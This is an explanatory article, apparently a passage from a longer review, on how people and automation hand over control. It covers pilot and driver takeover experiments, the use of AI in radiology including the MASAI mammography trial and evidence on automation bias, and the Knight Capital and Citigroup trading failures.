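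Jamieson and Skraaning see little evidence in the table for a general rule about automation. They are right that the pattern from the student experiments does not appear there, but only the experiment with air traffic controllers measured a takeover. The table is therefore better evidence that researchers have rarely tested professionals on takeovers than that professionals do not show the pattern.

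Their second objection is that designers can't rank real systems on a single scale. A report for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had tried to define fixed levels of automation for their pilots and then given up. Pilots can switch the autopilot, automatic thrust and flight director on and off in different combinations, and these have no single order from least to most automated. Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is better evidence because they had tried to use the levels in training and operations.

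David Kaber, an engineer who has long worked on levels of automation, concedes that the experimental results are inconsistent. By Jamieson and Skraaning's account, he still finds the levels useful and thinks designers should not discard them without a replacement. His *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019) calls for fuller descriptions of how people respond at different levels, so that researchers can build more detailed frameworks. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that more detail would fix a scheme that has predicted so poorly. They also reject keeping the levels for lack of an alternative, since that lack does not make the predictions more accurate.

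In 2020 Wickens and colleagues replied to the full version of the nuclear study. In the study, crews ran test procedures by hand or with one of three levels of computer assistance, and sometimes a valve failed to close. Crews with more assistance handled the fault no worse and scored higher on situation awareness.

The reply's most damaging objection is that the valve failed while the assistance kept working, so the crews never had to take over from it. A working assistant might well help them deal with a broken valve. Wickens and colleagues also criticise the awareness test, which asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, although their measured performance did not decline. The study also did not measure routine performance,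 and with eight crews in each group it may have been too small to detect a difference.

Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex workplaces. The nuclear study doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, but its flaws aren't evidence for the effect either. Jamieson and Skraaning have since published an article on what should count as an automation failure, and it drew fifteen commentaries.

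Slides published by NASA propose making automation more transparent, so that people can keep up with what it is doing. The aim is to reduce the harm from failures while keeping the benefits of automation. The 2014 meta-analysis found no benefit from better displays, but it included too few experiments to rule one out.

### Hancock's experiment with 12 pilots

Automating one task can also affect how well people do the others. Hancock (2013), in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance*, tested this with 12 pilots, whose experience ranged from just under 100 flying hours to 5,500. Each sat in a single-seat simulator and had three things to do:

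- **Tracking:** keep the aircraft on a path shown on the main display.
- **Monitoring:** watch five lights and four gauges at the upper left, and press a key when one showed a fault.
- **Targeting:** find a target on the ground, identify it as a cube, sphere or pyramid, and release the matching weapon.

Hancock automated only the targeting, so the pilots always did the tracking and monitoring. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and selected a weapon, but the pilot had to check the choice and release the weapon. Under full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

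Each pilot flew five trials. The first, third and fifth were fully manual and lasted four minutes each. The second and fourth lasted six minutes each, one with partial and one with full automation, and Hancock varied which came first. To make sure pilots monitored the automation, he had the computer choose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial. He also told the pilots that after the fully automated trial he would ask how many targets the system had correctly destroyed.

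| | Manual targeting | Partial automation | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking, according to the text and graph | Least accurate | More accurate | Most accurate |
| Time to respond to a light or gauge | No significant difference from either form of automation | 3.28 seconds | 3.81 seconds |
| Perceived workload | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

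The results section says that automation improved tracking, and the graph's caption agrees, but the average errors printed there are 1.19 for the manual trials and 1.37 for the automated ones, which would mean that automation made tracking worse. The mistake is more likely in the figures, because the text repeats several times that tracking improved. If Hancock accidentally swapped the two figures, automation reduced the error by about 13%, but the size of the improvement remains uncertain.

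Pilots responded to faults about half a second faster under partial than under full automation, even though partial automation left them more to do. Hancock attributes this to where they had to look. Under partial automation, the computer searched for targets and weapons fired only with the pilot's consent, so pilots could safely look away from the centre of the display to check the lights and gauges. Under full automation, the computer might fire while the pilot was looking elsewhere. Pilots who felt responsible for the result had to keep watching the targets, which left less attention for the instruments at the edge.

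This explanation is reasonable, but Hancock inferred it from the response times and the layout of the displays and did not report measuring eye movements. His question about the number of destroyed targets may also have produced part of the effect, because pilots who expected it had a good reason to watch the targets. Without that question, some might have ignored the targeting and responded to the instruments faster.

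Twelve pilots are enough to detect a large, consistent difference, and the difference in tracking between manual and automated trials was statistically strong. The half-second difference is much less certain. Working back from the published test result gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 1.04 seconds, so the true advantage could be anywhere from almost nothing to about a second. It was also one of several comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one would reach statistical significance by chance. The pilots' near-perfect targeting scores may have hidden other differences.

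Hancock concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release. The response times favour that design, but the tracking results favour full automation, and he acknowledges that it is hard to say how much tracking accuracy half a second of response time is worth. There may be good moral or legal reasons for a person to release the weapon, but they do not depend on this experiment. The experiment also does not show how well pilots take over after a failure, because they went back to manual targeting only between trials, when they were ready for it. Their performance stayed stable under those conditions.

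### Reaching for the wheel and understanding the road

Automated-driving experiments test takeovers more directly, usually by sounding an alert and timing the driver's response. In one experiment, drivers took an average of 2.3 seconds to respond to an urgent alert when there was no danger outside the car, and 2.1 seconds when there was. They took 17 seconds to respond to a four-stage alert that began by telling them to prepare for manual control. A countdown in the first message may have encouraged them to wait. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 64 metres in 2.3 seconds and about 470 metres in 17 seconds.

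A driver can respond quickly without knowing what to do, because reaching for the wheel is a practised movement that an alarm alone can trigger. To change lanes safely, the driver also has to find the nearby cars, judge how fast they are approaching and predict whether a gap will still be there in a few seconds. These tasks correspond to Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and they require several glances, because a single look in the mirror doesn't show how quickly another car is closing in. The pilot flying Air France 447 likewise moved his stick at once but never recognised the stall.

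A test that measures only how soon the driver touches the controls would give a good score to someone who quickly grabs the wheel and swerves into another car. Safer designs would have to allow time for the driver to understand the traffic. How much time the driver needs depends on the road and on what the driver was doing before the alert.

Researchers disagree on how much partial automation draws drivers' attention away from the road. In their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) describe earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that partial automation put drivers' mental workload at an unsuitable level, while others found it about the same as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

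### The cliff-edge principle

If people are poor at taking over, one solution is to avoid designs that require it. In *To automate or not to automate*, Young and Stanton (2023) propose the **cliff-edge principle**, which leaves a person in control of a task until a machine can do all of it with perfect reliability, then switches directly to full automation. They write that "anything in between only causes problems", and they think the most dangerous systems are those that almost always work, because people come to rely on them and are unprepared for the rare failure.

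Their detailed proposal is less strict than this sentence. They accept automating small parts of a task that need little conscious thought or exceed human abilities, such as stability control in cars. They also want machines to support people's judgement. For example, adaptive cruise control normally keeps a set distance from the car ahead. A car could instead use the system's sensors to warn the driver about that distance and leave the driver in charge of the speed.

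Hancock's result contradicts the strict version. Tracking was better with partially automated targeting than with manual targeting, and fault detection was better than with full automation. But the result fits the detailed proposal quite well, because the computer searched and the pilot made the final decision. The computer also chose the weapon, which goes further than the support Young and Stanton recommend, though the pilot could still refuse to release it.

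Hancock's experiment can't test automation that needs no human supervision. Its "full" automation sometimes chose the wrong weapon, and the pilots had to monitor it, so by Young and Stanton's standard it was still an intermediate design. The 2014 meta-analysis has the same limit, since it measured what happened when automation failed and a person had to step in. But it did find a possible boundary between analysis and action, which supports Young and Stanton's advice to use machines for information before using them for decisions.

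Delaying automated cars could also lead to avoidable deaths. Young and Stanton cite an estimate that automated cars only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 15 to 30 years, but they question whether such estimates allow for the problems people have when supervising the automation.

That reply works only against cars that rely on a driver to take over. A driverless car that pulls over when it can't cope is imperfect, but nobody inside has to take the wheel at short notice. The evidence on takeovers therefore supports a less demanding condition than perfection. Before removing a person from active control, designers should make sure the machine can handle its own failures safely without needing that person to take over quickly.

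## Radiology: where to place the handoff between AI and doctor

A scan stays the same while a doctor studies it, whereas a driver may have only seconds to take over from a car. Hospitals can therefore choose among several points for AI to hand over to a **radiologist**, a doctor who interprets medical images. Researchers have compared some of these options on real patients, most thoroughly in breast cancer screening.

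### From referral to treatment

El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, divide the path of a scan into nine stages. Researchers have tried AI at all of them:

| Stage | Example of what AI does |
|---|---|
| Ordering the scan | Matches the reason for the scan to guidelines |
| Insurance approval and billing | Suggests billing codes |
| Scheduling | Helps plan appointments and patient flow |
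| Preparing the examination | Helps choose the settings and radiation dose |
| Taking the images | Improves image quality |
| Assigning scans to radiologists | Moves urgent scans up the queue |
| Reading the images | Detects possible disease |
| Writing and sending the report | Drafts or structures the text |
| Follow-up | Finds overdue follow-up examinations |

The doctor who ordered the scan then decides on treatment. Most published research is about reading images and writing reports, with much less on the earlier and administrative stages. El Rai and colleagues think AI for insurance approval and billing is still at the feasibility stage and not close to routine use.

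The first handoff, from the referring doctor to the radiology department, often goes badly. Referrals may be incomplete, so radiologists have to piece together the reason for a scan from scattered notes. A tool that only reads the image doesn't fix this problem. In one project covering 266,029 outpatient orders, AI-assisted analysis raised the share in a structured format from 34.6% to 67.3%.

### How narrow approval encourages separate tools

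The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises each medical AI device for a stated, often narrow, use. Diagnostic Imaging's *Radiology Roundup of FDA News* (2026) for late November includes software that uses one type of breast scan to predict a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer. A month earlier, Diagnostic Imaging listed newly cleared software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from CT scans.

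Youn counted 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's public list through 2025. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, 76% of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 devices came through a streamlined route called 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

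This route favours tools that do one thing, because a company can compare software for detecting lung clots with earlier software for the same task. A company whose software reads everything on a chest scan has no such simple comparison and needs evidence for many findings. A hospital that wants help with lung clots and brain bleeds may therefore buy two products with separate alerts, each of which adds a handoff point. Neither product checks for anything else, so a radiologist still has to read every scan in full.

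The FDA's figures show that narrow approval and separate tools occur together, but not that narrow approval is the main reason the tools are separate. Developers also have technical reasons to start with one disease. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied lung-clot software trained on more than 15,000 scans on which experts had marked the clots. A system that covered every disease would need such annotations for each one.

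FDA approval also affects who makes the final decision. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the AI tools the FDA approves for clinical decisions typically support a doctor rather than act alone.

### What the doctor sees and who signs

Within those limits, hospitals and researchers have tried several arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the radiologist sees | Who is responsible for the result |
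|---|---|---|
| AI sorts the queue | The whole scan, sooner if the AI suspects disease | The radiologist who signs the report |
| AI and radiologist read together | The scan with the AI's marks, scores or probabilities | The radiologist who signs the report |
| AI drafts, doctors edit | The scan and a draft report | The doctor who signs the report, often a senior one |
| AI checks after the radiologists | At first, only the scan | The doctors who settle disagreements |
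| AI handles some scans alone | Nothing, for those scans | Unsettled |

An AI tool that sorts the queue usually also gives advice. When the lung-clot software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the queue and shows an orange alert. The radiologist sees a preview of the suspicious image with a heat map over it, and can open the full scan from there. A scan without a detected clot keeps its place and gets a grey mark. The radiologist therefore knows the software's result before looking at either kind of scan.

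An AI draft gives the doctor more to check. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes software that writes a chest X-ray report from the image and a brief patient history. Radiologists copy the draft into their own system in about three seconds, then edit it. In the hospital's standard workflow, a junior doctor writes the first version and a senior doctor reviews and signs it. If the junior doctor starts from an AI draft, the senior doctor needs to know, because a fluent report no longer shows that a colleague worked through the image.

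Hiding the AI's opinion at first keeps the radiologists' judgments independent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. This arrangement adds a check but saves no reading time. AuntMinnie reported in 2023 that, in the same project, one radiologist plus AI performed as well as two radiologists, as did AI alone.

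The clearest example of AI working alone comes from eye screening, not radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results at the clinic. The software detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

### The MASAI trial

Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The second reader finds some cancers that the first misses, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

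*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported the first results, which covered 80,033 women at four screening sites. After each mammogram was taken, the hospital's image system randomly assigned it to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. The radiologists knew the assignment, but the women and the staff who took the images didn't.

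In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists always saw the score. For scores of 8 to 10, they read the images before looking at the marks that the AI had placed on suspicious areas. The second radiologist could also see the first one's assessment, as in standard screening there. A radiologist always decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

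| AI risk score | Mammograms | Radiologists | AI marks | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

The AI failed to score another 306 mammograms, which went to standard reading.

Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the standard group. They made 46,345 readings in the AI group, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false alarm. Lång and colleagues estimate that the AI group needed 4.6 fewer months of one radiologist's work, assuming a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour. They did not measure the reading time, and a radiologist who reads alone may spend longer on each mammogram.

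The difference in cancers found narrowly missed statistical significance at this stage but became clear in the full trial of about 106,000 women. Sánchez reports detection rates of 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a 29% increase, with almost the same reduction in readings.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't settle whether it is safe to drop the second reader. **Interval cancers** are those that come to light after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years of the last one. They tend to have a worse outlook than cancers found at screening, and a rise would have suggested that single readers were missing dangerous cases. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published the final results:

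| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's designers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if its interval cancer rate was at most 20% higher. The measured rate was 12% lower, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, just inside the limit. This supports using the AI system with fewer readings, but it doesn't show that AI prevents interval cancers. A Diagnostic Imaging (2026) summary lists fewer interval cancers as a result of AI, but it also quotes the researchers as saying the study was "not powered to show superiority".

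The extra cancers may include some that would never have caused harm, and finding those raises sensitivity without helping the patient. In the first report, the AI group had 60 in situ cancers, which have not yet spread into surrounding tissue and sometimes never become dangerous, compared with 38 in the standard group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets the later data as a sign of real benefit, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. That is plausible, but Sánchez points out that MASAI was not designed to measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

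### Why MASAI tested a screening process rather than an algorithm

MASAI compared two ways of running a screening programme, whereas a test of the algorithm alone would compare its scores with the women's later diagnoses. The results therefore depended on much more than the scores. In the AI group, fewer mammograms had a second reading, some images carried marks from the software, and only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. Mammograms that the AI couldn't process still counted in the AI group. Of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, 114 were for symptoms the women reported, such as a lump, which the software had no information about.

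The radiologists also had considerable discretion. The software flagged 490 mammograms as extra high risk, and the radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the alarm was obviously false. They recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have added 301 women, equal to more than a third of all recalls in the AI group. The radiologists' decisions therefore partly explain the low rate of false alarms.

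Because all these features changed together, the trial can't show how many of the additional cancers were detected because of the scores, the marks or the way radiologists responded to them. Another hospital also can't assume that it will get the same results if it buys the software but lets inexperienced staff read alone. MASAI took place at one reading centre, with one make of mammography machine, and 14 of its 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues plan to run updated algorithms on the stored mammograms, which will show how the scores change but not how radiologists would react to the new scores.

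### Following bad advice and misusing good advice

Lång and colleagues showed radiologists the AI's scores to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers, but the same bias is dangerous when the AI is wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues measured this kind of automation bias in a 2023 experiment that Sánchez describes. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

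| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the best group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in a clinic, since the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of real products and no patient's care depended on the answers. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions.

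Doctors can also be misled when an AI fails to flag a cancer. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. This matters for MASAI, where a single radiologist read most mammograms knowing that the AI considered them low risk. However, the eye-tracking study was small and included an unusually large share of AI errors. MASAI's interval cancer results are better evidence about its own arrangement, and they did not show the increase that this effect could cause.

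People may defer to any confident adviser, not just a machine. In another experiment Sánchez cites, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gave false findings to AI agents instead of doctors and found that the supposed source did matter, though it isolated the effect of the source less cleanly than the physician experiment did.

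Agarwal and colleagues found a different problem, which arises even with a good AI. They asked 227 radiologists to assess chest X-rays with and without two kinds of help: the AI's estimated probability of each disease, and the patient's clinical history. They judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these diseases have no definitive test. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, yet on average its predictions did not improve their accuracy, while the clinical history did.

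The average concealed that radiologists did better with AI when it was confident and worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists give the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view (**automation neglect**), and they treat it as independent evidence even though both views come from the same X-ray. For example, a radiologist may suspect pneumonia because of a faint shadow, and the AI may report a raised probability because of the same shadow. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice becomes too sure. In the researchers' model, automation neglect alone only reduces the benefit of AI, whereas double counting can make a diagnosis worse than it would be without AI.

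The two sets of findings are compatible because a radiologist can give too little weight to advice that is usually right and still follow it when it is wrong. The form of the advice may also matter, since Dratsch and colleagues showed participants a single rating after ten correct examples, while Agarwal and colleagues showed theirs probabilities. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) re-analysed the X-ray data alongside a new experiment and again found automation neglect in both.

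Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists and 117,063 scans for lung clots in clinical practice at an American health system. In the first year with AI, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it reported. By the second year they rejected 12%, and the rate then levelled off. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Rejection rates can't distinguish the two without an independent record of which patients had clots.

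Some patients whom a radiologist had diagnosed with a clot when the AI found none had another scan within 30 days. In 54% of those follow-up scans, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot. This is only limited evidence that the original diagnoses were wrong, because treatment may have cleared the clots.

### The case for separating the roles

If doctors combine their judgement with AI so poorly, one answer is to stop asking them to. Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard and co-author of the X-ray study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol argued for this in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three proposals:

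- **AI first:** AI prepares the case, for example by collecting the patient's history, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- **Doctor first:** the radiologist interprets the images, and AI then writes the report and suggests follow-up.
- **Case allocation:** AI handles some scans alone, radiologists handle others, and they share the rest.

A hospital might use different arrangements at different times, with the AI going first on chest X-rays overnight, for example, and the doctor going first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes and a new system of clinical certification, because the FDA's safety review doesn't cover how a tool fits into a hospital's work. Rajpurkar co-founded a radiology AI company (Radiology Business, *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’ between AI*), which gives him a commercial interest in the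 subject.

The X-ray experiment supports case allocation most directly. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best division would send most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar result in fact-checking. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the rest. Showing those people the AI's prediction added almost nothing, though it did no harm on average. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar later refined his proposal so that clinicians would see the AI's advice only when they were unsure.

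MASAI's results allow a rough estimate of how much work case allocation could save radiologists. If AI alone had cleared the mammograms with scores of 1 to 7, radiologists would have avoided about two thirds of the readings they still made. At most six of the 244 cancers they found would have gone undetected at that screening, or 0.15 per 1,000 women. By comparison, Lång and colleagues cite an estimate that a second human reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000. MASAI did not test this allocation, since a radiologist looked at every mammogram, and the calculation does not address what would happen to women who had reported a lump.

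MASAI also weakens the broader claim that doctors and AI shouldn't work on the same images. Its radiologists saw the AI's scores and marks and still found more cancers with fewer readings. The results may differ from those of the X-ray experiment because the tasks differed. Radiologists in MASAI had to decide whether a woman needed further tests for one disease, and they could inspect the places the AI marked, whereas the X-ray participants had to combine probabilities for several diseases. MASAI also used the AI to allocate radiologists' time, which accounts for part of its success.

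Separation doesn't remove every handoff problem either. If AI summarises the patient's history and leaves out an earlier cancer, a radiologist who works from the summary may never learn of it. If AI writes the report after the radiologist has finished, someone must check that it kept the radiologist's doubts. Only full allocation avoids such handoffs, but it leaves no doctor to notice a confident mistake.

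Supporters of shared work have other objections. *Beyond autonomy*, an opinion article, argues for AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors and cites a study in which experts abandoned correct judgements because the AI disagreed. That finding is at least as strong an argument against letting doctors and AI share a case. Alex Moehring, a co-author of both studies of human-AI collaboration, told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that hospitals could instead train people to reason better about AI predictions, or that developers could train AI to look for what doctors tend to miss. If the AI drew on different information, doctors would be less likely to count the same evidence twice.

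Training alone may not be enough to protect doctors from an AI's mistakes. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, deliberate errors in an AI's advice made physicians' reasoning worse, even though all 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI. But the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

Legal responsibility is also unresolved. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to be legally responsible for harm from an AI system, while another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. A radiologist held responsible for a scan they never saw would come close to Elish's moral crumple zone. Hospitals would need to settle who is responsible before letting AI clear scans alone.

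Allocation could also weaken radiologists' skills, as Bainbridge warned about process plants. The best medical evidence comes from Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel. According to Sánchez, they found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures done without AI before it became routine in their clinics, and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison covered only three months before and three months after the change and was not randomised, so other changes may have contributed. Radiologists who received only the difficult scans would keep practising on those but would see fewer of the normal images against which they recognise disease.

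### Whether a faster alert leads to faster treatment

An early alert benefits patients only if it leads someone to act sooner. Few manufacturers have evidence that their devices benefit patients. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only three to studies of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital.

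The health system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied used an AI to move suspected lung clots to the front of the queue, but diagnosis got no faster. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis stayed at 3.6 hours after the AI was introduced, and for patients with clots it rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours. Death rates after 30 days, 90 days and one year were roughly unchanged. Lung clots should be a promising case for this use of AI, because they can kill quickly and treatment works.

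The researchers see a gain in productivity because the total number of scans rose by 16% without causing delays. They also report that each radiologist's monthly number of these scans nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4. The increase in total scans explains only a small part of that, so the hospitals had probably also changed how they divided the work. The study doesn't yet separate the AI's effect from such changes. An earlier study it cites also found no faster reporting or patient turnaround nine months after a hospital introduced AI for lung clots.

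One likely reason is that the AI starts work only after the scan is taken. It can't shorten the wait for the scanner, and moving a scan up the queue helps little if the queue is short. The alert also goes to the radiologist, who still has to read the scan and tell the doctor treating the patient.

In stroke care, alerting the whole team did save time. Sánchez describes a trial at four American-style comprehensive stroke centres, which introduced the system in random order. Software looked for a blockage in a large brain artery, and a secure messaging system alerted the team. Among 243 treated patients, doctors began removing the clot about 11 minutes sooner. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better, and it tested the software and the messaging together. The messaging may have mattered as much as the detection, because it took the finding straight to the people who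 would treat the patient.

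## Trading: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

In the stroke trial, alerts went straight to people who could act on them. Staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, received 97 automated emails pointing to a software fault before the stock market opened on 1 August 2012, but nobody acted on them. Knight's computers then traded out of control for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London typed a number into the wrong field and created a $444 billion order to sell shares. Automatic limits blocked most of it, but the bank still sold $1.4 billion of shares.

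### Knight: old code on one server

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Its router, SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm and sent them to exchanges. It could split one "parent" order into several "child" orders, depending on how many shares were available. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how a software update made the router send child orders without stopping.

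Knight wrote new router code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start for small investors' orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, so that "yes" would switch on the new code instead of Power Peg.

Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending child orders indefinitely.

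A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code, and Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check. The same flag therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installs the new code in stages and misses one server |
| 1 August, 8:01 | An internal system starts emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled" |
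| 9:30 | The market opens. The eighth server sends child orders without stopping, and senior staff see a large position building up |
| Between 9:30 and about 10:15 | Staff look for the fault while trading continues. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which makes the problem worse |
| About 10:15 | Knight stops sending the orders |

The SEC gives the length of the episode but no clock time for the attempted fix, so the last two times are approximate.

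Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its trading also moved market prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

### The unread emails and the failed fix

Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Pre-market orders had triggered them, separately from the 212 orders that caused the losses. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring these messages could have prevented the disaster. But staff would also have had to understand the messages, and "Power Peg disabled" could have seemed harmless to anyone who did not know that the function should no longer have been on the servers.

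After the market opened, another part of Knight's order system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. Senior staff could see the unwanted trades collecting in an account for trades the firm's systems could not match to an order. The account also held positions from other sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

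The technology team had to diagnose the fault while the router was still trading. They removed the newly installed code from the seven servers that had been working properly, a common response to a software failure. But incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code it started Power Peg on those servers. Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting the router would have given them time to find the cause.

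An automatic limit would have stopped the orders much sooner. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so an enforced limit would have tripped almost at once. Even a $100 million limit would have tripped in less than a minute. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

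Knight had also received a warning the previous October, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup: 58 million in the wrong field

Two British regulators investigated the Citigroup error: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the firm's systems. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) adds a history of earlier failures.

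On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a Citigroup trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's trade. A tool that traders used to build **baskets**, or groups of share orders, was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the order management system. The form had one field for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the units field, although each unit was worth more than $7,600.

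The trader then checked a field that normally showed the order's value. The price feed behind it was down, so the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader, who had expected 58 million, carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

The order then went through these stages:

1. **Entry:** the system created 349 share orders. **$444 billion**
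2. **Hard limits:** the order system blocked 58 of them, worth $248 billion. **$196 billion left**
3. **Warnings and confirmation:** the trader overrode the warnings and confirmed the remaining 291 orders. **Still $196 billion**
4. **Entry into the trading system:** this system rejected seven orders, worth $7 billion, because of missing data and closed markets. **$189 billion left**
5. **Controls during trading:** four controls suspended 242 orders, worth $163 billion. **$24.6 billion still free to trade**
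6. **Cancellation:** the trader cancelled everything at 09:10:30. **$1.4 billion already sold**

Subtracting the suspended orders from $189 billion leaves $26 billion. The FCA's figure of $24.6 billion may leave out the shares already sold.

The amount sold was small partly because the trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. After about 14 minutes, it had executed less than 1% of the orders it had received. An algorithm designed to sell immediately could have done far more damage in that time. Even so, Citigroup lost $48 million, and an index of European shares outside Britain fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says the fall coincided with Citigroup's orders but does not say they caused it.

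### Why limits worked better than warnings

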